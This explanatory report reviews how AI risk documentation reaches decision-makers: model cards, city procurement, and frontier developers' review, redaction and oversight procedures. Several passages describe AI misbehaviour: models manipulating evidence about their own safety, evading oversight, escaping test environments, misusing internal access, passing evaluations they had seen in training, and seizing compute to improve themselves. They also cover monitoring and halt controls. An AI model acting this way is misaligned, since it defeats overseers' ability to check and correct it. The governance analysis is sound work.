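Poor communication begins with documents that readers can't use. In one study in the review, people without technical training used documentation to assess a model's risks, and many could not correctly state the model's basic purpose. One participant said, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds" of searching for an answer. Many practitioners only glance at a document and then arrange a meeting with its writers. That works well if the writers are nearby, but the conversation seldom leaves a record, and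 the writers may have moved on before the next team needs them.

Letting readers try the system may help. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) describes cards, developed with experts and then evaluated with non-experts, that let readers explore both the documentation and the model. Readers need less statistical training to notice a wrong answer to a question they typed than to interpret a table of error rates. But a product manager who tries the system a few times and sees no problems could underestimate a failure that occurs in 15 of 1,000 conversations.

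Lack of knowledge is part of what limits ethical action. Practitioners who misunderstand how bias arises sometimes write that it isn't relevant to their system. Others identify a problem but leave it out of the document. They may feel unqualified to speculate about how strangers will use the model, worry that a list of concerns would give readers a false sense of security, or want to avoid personal responsibility. Winecoff and Bogen think it plausible that some also fear legal trouble or bad publicity if outsiders obtain the document, but they offer no direct evidence for this.

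Training can help people recognise harm, but it won't protect them when they report it. One of Boyd's participants said it was "important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job". Several others said they would consult the company's lawyers, and several wanted an independent body to turn to. Boyd suggests including ethical problems in job descriptions and rewarding engineers who find them with good reviews, raises and promotions. Such rewards would give engineers a reason to report problems and make them less afraid to do so, but they would need careful design, because engineers might report trivial concerns to improve their reviews.

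The tool people use to write documentation affects its accuracy and content. In a laboratory study that Winecoff and Bogen describe, people who had to write documentation in a separate tool made more errors and noted fewer ethical considerations than people who wrote it in their usual one. Several of the data scientists in Heger's study thought that code was the best documentation because it stays up to date and shows exactly how a team produced its data. This is reasonable for technical facts, but code that removes 10,000 records rarely includes the reason for removing them or a warning about which people are now missing from the data.

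Practitioners would like software to do as much of the writing as possible so that they can finish sooner, but datasheets were designed to be filled in by people so that writers would stop and think. Software can count records, list software libraries and calculate statistics. People still have to explain why they chose the data, which uses they rejected and what their reviewers decided. If software updates the figures every night but nobody revisits the explanations, the document will look current even though its most important parts are old. A sensible compromise is to automate the technical facts and spend the time saved on a few questions about harm, each with a named person who must act on the answer.

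Companies can remove some of these barriers by redesigning the document. A short card helps readers, and a form inside the engineers' usual software reduces mistakes, but neither gives an engineer authority over a launch date. The experience of the practitioners Miceli studied suggests that once people have noticed a risk, the main obstacles are incentives and power. The studies are too few and too different to determine how much each barrier contributes.

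### Organisations that buy AI

Many organisations depend on documents about systems they did not build. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in technology or innovation departments, and some led them. All seven cities were using AI obtained from outside, and five could not develop their own. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and risk assessment forms where they could get them.

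Cities buy AI under old rules that also apply to pencils and school buses. Some have added questions about AI to the process, but the old rules still determine who gets to ask them. For example, purchases below a cost threshold need less scrutiny, so employees can acquire cheap or free AI tools without the usual checks, even though a free chatbot may give residents advice just as bad as an expensive one's.

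Like the practitioners inside AI companies, these employees have to judge a system from somebody else's account, fit the work into procedures designed for other purposes, and persuade colleagues with more power. Boyd's result may apply to them too, since a buyer also reads about an unfamiliar system and may notice more with a good document at hand. This is only a plausible guess, however, because nobody in Boyd's experiment was deciding on a purchase.

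Companies that build AI can act on a risk much more directly than those that buy it. A product manager at the company behind the health chatbot can ask an engineer for the three failed conversations, and the engineer can change the filter that afternoon. A city employee usually has to ask a supplier, which knows far more about the system and has a commercial interest in the sale. According to Johnson and colleagues, cities often have little leverage over AI suppliers and struggle to settle which responsibilities fall to each side once the system is in use. Buyers can rarely change the model itself, so they act on a risk by refusing the purchase, negotiating conditions or restricting how staff use the product.

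The interviews are good evidence of how city employees describe their work, but they can't show how often a document changed a purchase. Large cities are also over-represented because the researchers found participants through personal contacts. Smaller cities may have nobody whose job includes reading a risk assessment. A city has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, when it can still refuse to buy. It loses that opportunity when a free tool skips the purchasing process.

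## How do risk findings reach the people who decide on a frontier model?

The executives of a frontier developer seldom test a model themselves. Specialists examine it and write up what they find, colleagues criticise the write-up, and a few senior people then decide on the model. A board or similar body usually hears about the decision afterwards.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all follow some version of this procedure for their most capable models. They differ in who does the criticising, when executives need someone else's agreement, and whether any of these steps happen before company staff start using a model.

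### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, specialists inside the company assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. For each threat, they describe what the models can do and how they behave, the safeguards in place, and the risk that remains. They also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The threats include chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates research, especially AI research.

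The drafters must also report any departures from safeguards the company had described earlier. The August 2026 report disclosed a serious one, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap in filtering lasted eleven months, until April 2026. An executive who saw only the models' test results would not have known about it.

Anthropic then asks its staff to critique the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually consults trusted outside experts as well. The policy does not specify which employees take part or how many.

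In 2025, Anthropic had two groups criticize a pilot risk report: its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which challenges the company's own safety claims, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Both saw evidence that was not in the report, took part in several rounds of revision, and wrote reviews stating how far they trusted the conclusions. They agreed with its assessment of the overall level of risk but doubted some of the arguments. Anthropic says the exercise led it to substantially revise its threat models, its accounts of how a model could cause harm. Criticism can therefore improve the analysis, but the pilot doesn't show what happens when reviewers reject the main conclusion, since both agreed with it.

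METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judges that this section of the February 2026 Risk Report does not support its conclusion. For the review, METR had access to a draft of Anthropic's internal review, five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders can evidently find weaknesses that remain in a report after internal criticism.

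Anthropic also had a Claude model check the draft of the August report for omissions and excessive redaction, according to The Next Web. Software can read a long document without getting tired, but this model belonged to the same family as the models being assessed. Anthropic warns in its policy that future AI systems might manipulate evidence about their own safety, so such a check can only supplement human criticism.

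The report, the internal criticism and any outside comments available by then go next to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision. The officer is a staff member who oversees the policy, approves decisions on developing and deploying models, and settles questions about what the rules mean. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

Sending the criticism along with the report is a useful safeguard. In the invented health chatbot company, each summary replaced the one before it, so the directors never learned about the user with chest pain. At Anthropic, a specialist's written objection should reach the chief executive. But the August document is 186 pages long, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so a busy reader may still depend on a summary.

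After approving the report, the chief executive and the officer must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Both bodies can question the decision, but it doesn't usually need their consent.

### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

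The two bodies must consent when Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' AI already creates much of the same risk.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a terrorist group would have a 2% chance of carrying out a devastating attack with help from a new model, and a 1.9% chance with a rival's model that is already on sale. The new model's absolute risk is 2%, but it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk. If the argument that the model adds little risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

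The argument may be correct, but every developer can use it to excuse its own model by pointing to the others. If they all do, the models stay on sale and the 2% risk remains. It makes sense to require approval from people further removed from the competition.

If AI across the industry poses a high risk and Anthropic relies even partly on the comparison, the report must also analyse competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and Anthropic's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if the comparison plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision would need approval, interprets the policy, including what counts as a major role. Read literally, the rule also doesn't require approval for a report that accepts a high risk because of the model's benefits alone. The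 board and the trust would learn of that decision afterwards.

The trust can also ask for an external review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. According to thezvi, it had not asked for a review by the time of the August report. An external review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information important to judging the risk. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive five weeks after the board saw the report. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

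### Models that only Anthropic's staff use

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos, its top model, and does not plan to release it. A review that began only at public launch would never cover such a model.

Under the policy, a Risk Report must cover an internally deployed model if Anthropic determines that it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to start using the model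 and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

These duties mostly apply after staff have begun to use the model. The 30 days start when the company itself makes a finding about the risk, so a slow assessment also delays the deadline. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a separate review before internal deployment (section 2.18). That timing matters because a model that writes code or runs experiments inside the company could do damage within days, well before anyone has to publish an analysis.

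Findings about internal models can also come from monitoring them in use. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search those records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. An alarm from such a system would require a quick decision, so a report written every three to six months would be too slow.

### OpenAI's advisers and leadership

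Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for the most severe risks, the main reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group receives Capabilities Reports, which cover what a model can do and whether it has crossed a danger threshold, and Safeguards Reports, which cover the protections and how well they work.

The group then recommends which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The recommendation makes a finding harder to ignore quietly, because leadership has to overrule a panel of colleagues. The committee benefits from this only if it sees the original recommendation as well as the final decision.

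A model's danger level determines when OpenAI has to act. If a model reaches the level called High, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have reduced the risks enough. At the next level, Critical, it must also have such safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, to its model Astra, and explained why in *Path to Astra* in September 2026. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

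OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Before deploying a model, OpenAI must write down why the remaining risk is acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where available, outside experts. It must also record foreseeable conditions that might invalidate this justification.

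That last requirement helps later decision-makers. Suppose OpenAI considers a model safe because only 50 vetted organisations can use it. If a sales team later proposes opening the model to everyone, the written condition shows that the original approval no longer applies. In the European Union, OpenAI must update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

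This second framework covers internal deployment only in part. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal ones that might get around human oversight. An internal model that obeyed its overseers but could help an employee build a weapon would apparently fall outside it. The *Preparedness Framework* fills some of this gap through its rule on Critical models.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

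The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI divided this work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risks.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputes that different people lead the different subjects. The Financial Times has not withdrawn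 its report.

How the work is divided matters more than whether the team still exists in name. Subject leaders may know their own areas better than a general team would, but someone has to combine their findings. For example, a cyber specialist might find that a model can break into servers, while a specialist in AI self-improvement finds that it can run research projects alone. Each result could look manageable on its own, but a model with both abilities might be able to steal computing power and use it to improve itself. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could spot this if both findings reach them in enough detail.

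### Has OpenAI replaced its framework?

OpenAI announced a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* on 18 August 2026, after finding that Astra might reach the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that another version of the framework was in preparation.

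OpenAI does not appear to have released the new version of its framework by mid-November. On 1 September, it was still rating Astra under the existing one. At the end of September, it said it was working on a framework for the documents it wants to require during training, and on 18 November it published a general account of its reviews. These posts indicate what the new rules may contain, but they do not replace the old rules on who decides.

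### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes that the company's researchers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, so it may learn unwanted ways of succeeding. OpenAI aspires to make these documents full safety cases, but it doubts that they can yet match those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

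OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. A safety case for training would require a company to decide whether to continue a run and to give reasons for continuing. Without one, a run that started months earlier may continue simply because nobody has stopped it.

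OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in a review, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

| Stage | Main danger | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The model escapes from its test environment | Isolated environments without live internet access |
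| Internal deployment | The model misuses its access to company systems | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers misuse the model, or it misbehaves on a large scale | Safeguards against both |

Internal deployment is a large step because it gives the model much more access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, staff can connect such a model to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then watches for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. It has also built a control room that can halt a model's output in research tasks within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Most of the delay in an emergency is therefore likely to come from noticing the problem and deciding to give the order.

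These reviews cover internal use more clearly than OpenAI's legal framework does. Their weak point is that the Safety Advisory Group "may" join them but doesn't have to. If the group or somebody else can choose which reviews it joins, a model could move into internal use without the group examining the evidence. Skipping the group might be sensible for a small update to a familiar model, but a fixed rule requiring it to review new or more capable models would make mistakes less likely.

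On 16 November, OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will become "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

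Critics told NPR that this fell short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the critic Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The assessors may well find faults in the tests they examine, but they will find it harder to learn about worries that staff have discussed but never written into a report. They also have no say in whether a model advances.

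### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff write a safety case when a model reaches a capability threshold, and the model can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council. A council can bring more kinds of expertise to the decision than two executives, but its independence depends on who sits on it and who appoints them.

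In September 2025, Google DeepMind also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for advanced AI research. Like Anthropic, it therefore recognises that a model could dangerously speed up AI development even if it is never released to customers.

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, staff record a model's capabilities before and after adding safeguards. They then recommend deployment if they can argue that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the benefits outweigh it. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Delegation may save time, but the delegate who makes the decision might be several levels below anyone whose budget could cover a long delay.

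| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes? | Specialists draft the Risk Report | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff write a safety case | Staff record test results and recommend deployment |
| Who challenges? | Colleagues, and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group, with some outside experts | Internal governance body | Outside experts where appropriate |
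| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the trust | Company leadership | Internal governance body | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Who is told afterwards? | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee oversees; OpenAI Ireland's board does so for the EU | No fixed internal recipient; governments in some serious cases | No fixed recipient; internal audit covers the procedure |
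| Is internal deployment covered? | Yes, for models with significantly greater risks of certain kinds | Yes, through stage reviews, but only partly in the legal framework | Large-scale use of models that reach AI research thresholds | Testing starts during training, but the approval rule concerns deployment |

The entries for Google DeepMind and Microsoft reflect their 2025 frameworks, and either company may have changed its practice since then. The table compares written procedures, so a company with detailed rules may look better than one with vaguer rules and more careful managers.

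### Should people who answer for revenue decide?

The main criticism of these procedures is that the people who judge the risk are also responsible for the company's income. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to ITPro, he cited 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control. These are one side's claims in a new lawsuit.

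This conflict of interest matters even when executives are honest. Suppose that releasing a model now rather than in three months would earn a company an extra $500 million, but would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. The company can lose no more than its entire value, say $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. An executive who correctly calculates the effect on the company would release the model now, even though the expected harm to everyone is twice the company's gain.

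Pressure can bias an executive's judgment of risk, and uncertainty makes that bias worse. If the chance of disaster could be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the executive may settle on the lower end without noticing the bias. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. Its policy bars organisations that externally review its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, but has no such rule for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose decision matters far more than the external reviews.

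Companies also have reasons for leaving the decision with executives. The most practical is that safeguards require money, staff and computing power, which executives can move between projects. A safety panel may recommend monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs, but somebody must take that computing power from another project. Leaving the decision with executives also makes it clear who was responsible if something goes wrong.

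Anthropic and OpenAI also stress the need for judgement. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI weighs all the evidence instead of relying on test scores alone. This is a good argument against letting a formula decide. But it doesn't show that the chief executive should have the last word, because a committee without responsibility for sales could also exercise judgement.

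Anthropic's argument about competition is more difficult. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies may set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Executives are well placed to know what rivals are doing, but the argument also supports earning the revenue, so they may accept it too easily. Anthropic requires the board and the trust to approve decisions that rest largely on comparisons with rivals. This is a sensible safeguard, though it would be stronger if someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer decided when it applies.

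A safety panel with full control would have the opposite bias. Its members would be blamed for an accident but gain little from a successful release, so they might refuse too often. Delays can also harm other people, for example if a model could help hospitals or find security flaws before criminals do. Executives do sometimes choose caution despite its drawbacks. OpenAI has paused training runs, although a few pauses aren't enough to tell how executives decide in less public cases.

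The companies' reasons justify giving executives a large say in the decision, but not letting them decide alone when the risk is high or their own experts object. In those cases, a company could require a second approval from people with no financial stake in the release. Anthropic itself says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and determine whether their safety arguments are adequate. Until that happens, it would help to know how often executives overrule their advisers. If OpenAI's leadership accepted all of, say, 40 recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, it might be listening carefully, or the group might have learned to recommend only what leadership would accept. Outsiders would need to see the group's early drafts as well as the final count to tell which.

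## How does the version employees read differ from the one the public reads?

Anthropic prepares each Risk Report in three versions. At least 200 employees receive the complete text, all staff with regular security clearance receive a version with a few passages removed, and the public receives a redacted version. A member of the public can therefore read the company's conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it.

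Anthropic says it may remove a passage from the public version if the law or a contract forbids disclosing it, or if it contains trade secrets, private details about a person, or information that would help someone cause harm. The company aims to remove as little as possible. It must disclose every redaction in the public version and tries to give a brief reason for each, but it warns that many of these reasons will be very general. For example, the table of contents of its February 2026 report lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted", without naming its subject.

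| Reader | Text | What Anthropic may remove |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | Complete report | Nothing |
| All regular-clearance staff | Minimally redacted report | Material too sensitive to circulate widely inside the company |
| Outside reviewers in a formal review | Nearly complete report, sometimes divided among several reviewers | Only what the law forbids it to share, or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights |
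| The public | Redacted report that discloses each redaction | Legally restricted, proprietary, dangerous or private information |

A company can redact a report without misleading the public. Suppose the company behind the invented health chatbot finds that its dosage filter fails in 40 of 1,000 tests when users misspell medicines in a certain way. The company could leave out the type of misspelling, because publishing it would help people get around the filter, and still publish the 4% failure rate. An outsider could then judge the risk almost as well as an employee. If the company hid the whole paragraph, the outsider would read about the filter without learning that it fails.

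### Why most employees no longer get the full report

Anthropic's earlier risk reports also had a fuller internal version. Anthropic (2025) redacted parts of its pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and asked its internal and outside reviewers to comment on the redactions. In a similar February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Its Stress-Testing Team and its other technical employees could still read the removed text.

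Until July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to share the unredacted Risk Report with all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.4 of the policy instead requires sharing it with at least 200 people. Anthropic explained that some information may be both material to its risk assessment and so sensitive that fewer employees should see it, especially as the company grows.

This is a reasonable security argument. A secret known to thousands of people is hard to keep, and an employee might steal it or reveal it by accident. Anthropic was already planning stricter internal access in October 2024. Its security plans from that month, which it keeps on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included several levels of clearance and detailed limits on the data each employee could reach.

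But according to the same explanation, the missing passages may be material. An ordinary employee who finds the report convincing can't know whether reading the rest would change their mind. The minimum of 200 readers is also fixed, so it would be a fifth of the staff in a company of 1,000 people but only 4% in a company of 5,000. Anthropic has not promised to include people from any particular team, so all 200 could in principle work closely with the people who wrote the report.

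Under the same update, a Risk Report describes the company as it stood on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, which gives the writers time to be thorough without adding last-minute news. Anthropic used the full 30 days for the August 2026 report, which it published on the 14th and which covered the period up to 15 July. Employees may already know about something that happened in those weeks, while the public might not learn of it until the next report.

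### Could an employee spot a misleading redaction?

To protect the public, Anthropic relies partly on people who can compare the complete report with the public one. It calls a report "significantly redacted" if the public version omits so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that judgment. Employees cannot, but Anthropic notes that many of them will have the full text and can raise concerns.

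How many people read the report closely matters more than how many receive it. If each close reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a misleading gap, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 close readers will report it, but only about a 10% chance that at least one of 10 will. Few recipients are likely to read all 186 pages of the August report closely.

Employees also know things that outsiders don't, which can make a misleading passage harder for them to notice. An engineer who remembers an incident may understand a vague sentence about it at once and not realise that an outsider would learn nothing from it. Anthropic could make such passages easier to notice by marking the differences between the versions and asking a few employees who had not worked on the report to read the public one first.

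Even a correct complaint may have limited consequences, because a significantly redacted report needs an external review only if it also covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research. In a full review, the outside experts must comment on the redactions without revealing the redacted content. They consider how much Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any redacted passage bears on their disagreements with the report. The last question is the most useful to public readers, who otherwise can't tell which redactions matter.

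### Claude's review of the August report

For the August report, Anthropic tried another way of comparing the public account with what the company knew. It gave Mythos 5, one of its Claude models, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked the model whether the draft misrepresented anything, left anything out or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web.

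The section under review covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend while people rely on it for important work. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this section the most formal of the report's three main risk analyses.

The model begins its review by acknowledging that it is a Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models. It calls the section candid and largely faithful to the company's views, then makes three criticisms. One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment, although a less detailed account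 might have been safe to publish.

The leak matters because a model that has trained on an evaluation may recognise it and behave well for that reason alone, just as a student who has seen the exam paper may get a high mark without understanding the subject. A reader who didn't know about the leak would give the results too much weight.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report. It said that with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. Readers of the review therefore get a more accurate picture than people who read only the section or a summary of it. The incident remained redacted. Anthropic chooses when to publish within a window of three to six months, so it could probably have delayed briefly to fix known problems.

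The review also disclosed that the rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty. Anthropic later repeated this explanation in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The disclosure is useful to public readers because they can't tell from the word "low" alone whether well-informed people disagreed about the rating.

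The model that wrote the review could search far more internal material in 24 minutes than a person could, and its criticisms were specific enough for people to check. If it wrongly claims that an evaluation leaked, for example, an engineer can look at the training data. Its praise is weaker evidence, because the model has a conflict of interest and could also share the blind spots of the Claude models that Anthropic's staff use in their work.

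The model also had access only to written records, so it could have missed a worry that two researchers discussed over lunch. Anthropic chose the model, the question and the records, and decided whether to publish the answer. The company could test this kind of reviewer by removing 20 known problems from a practice draft and counting how many of the omissions the model detects. Even if it detected 18, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The test would also cover only problems that somebody already knew about.

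### What METR could see and publish

METR, the non-profit evaluator, also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, working from the internal version. It questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR's review supports the rating more strongly than it supports the report's argument, because a reviewer may agree with a conclusion based on its own tests or general knowledge and still find that the report does not justify it.

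METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6, says that Anthropic generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. It found significant problems with the reasoning and with the interpretation of some results.

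METR (2026) published both its original review of that section and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. METR said it would publish another update if the changes in the public report affected its opinion. Publishing both reviews let readers see that criticism had led to revisions. But the revisions evidently didn't solve the main problem, since METR's verdict was still negative in the updated review.

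An outside reviewer that sees secret material usually has to let the company control some of what it publishes. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, formal reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about the company's conduct. METR accepted similar limits in a separate study, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and state whether its findings depended on hidden evidence.

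Anthropic used the right extensively, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR reported that much of the evidence it had found most informative was missing, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence could also support several interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

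The study estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers who doubt that the acceleration will continue would particularly want to see. A shortage of computing power, for example, could slow progress again.

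These results could affect which redaction rules apply to Anthropic. Its threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, if AI is plausibly responsible for much of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the study and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. If Anthropic agreed, it would have to obtain an external review of any significantly redacted Risk Report covering a model past the threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and therefore when this review becomes compulsory.

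### The reports that the law requires

Anthropic's versions for staff and the public follow its own voluntary policy. Laws in California, New York and the European Union add another reader, the regulator, who may receive information that neither staff nor the public sees. In the guide introduced earlier, Oscar Delaney, Sambhav Maheshwari and three colleagues compare these laws and propose one format for the reports.

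California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use and the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, they must consider whether their safeguards are adequate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains nearly the same text.

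Both laws leave the safety standard largely to the developer. A developer must describe its plan and follow it, but the laws set no minimum for how good the plan has to be. A summary with detailed test results and one with only general assurances could therefore both comply.

A quarterly schedule can also miss a model's entire period of internal use. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model publicly on 7 April, six weeks later. If such a period begins at a random time, there is about a 54% chance that it falls entirely between two reports 13 weeks apart. The regulator would then first read about the risk after the announcement. This supports the guide's proposal to tie reports to new internal models instead of the calendar.

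The position in the European Union is less clear. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't explicitly settle whether internal use counts. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, which helps them comply with the Act, must also send the European AI Office a model report describing how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, supervise or test other models. They must also describe their security measures and guard against theft or sabotage by employees or by the models.

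In the proposed format, the developer reports on means, motive and opportunity for each of the guide's two sources of danger, which are misbehaviour by the AI and misuse by insiders. The three categories come from criminal investigation.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI misbehaves | Skill at research, programming and hidden reasoning | Behaviour in tests that tempt it to misbehave, and misbehaviour already observed | Its permissions, the monitoring of its work and tests of those controls |
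| An insider misuses it | How much more it helps than public models, and how well its safeguards resist attack | Staff vetting and records of security violations | How many people have each level of access, and what would stop or detect them |

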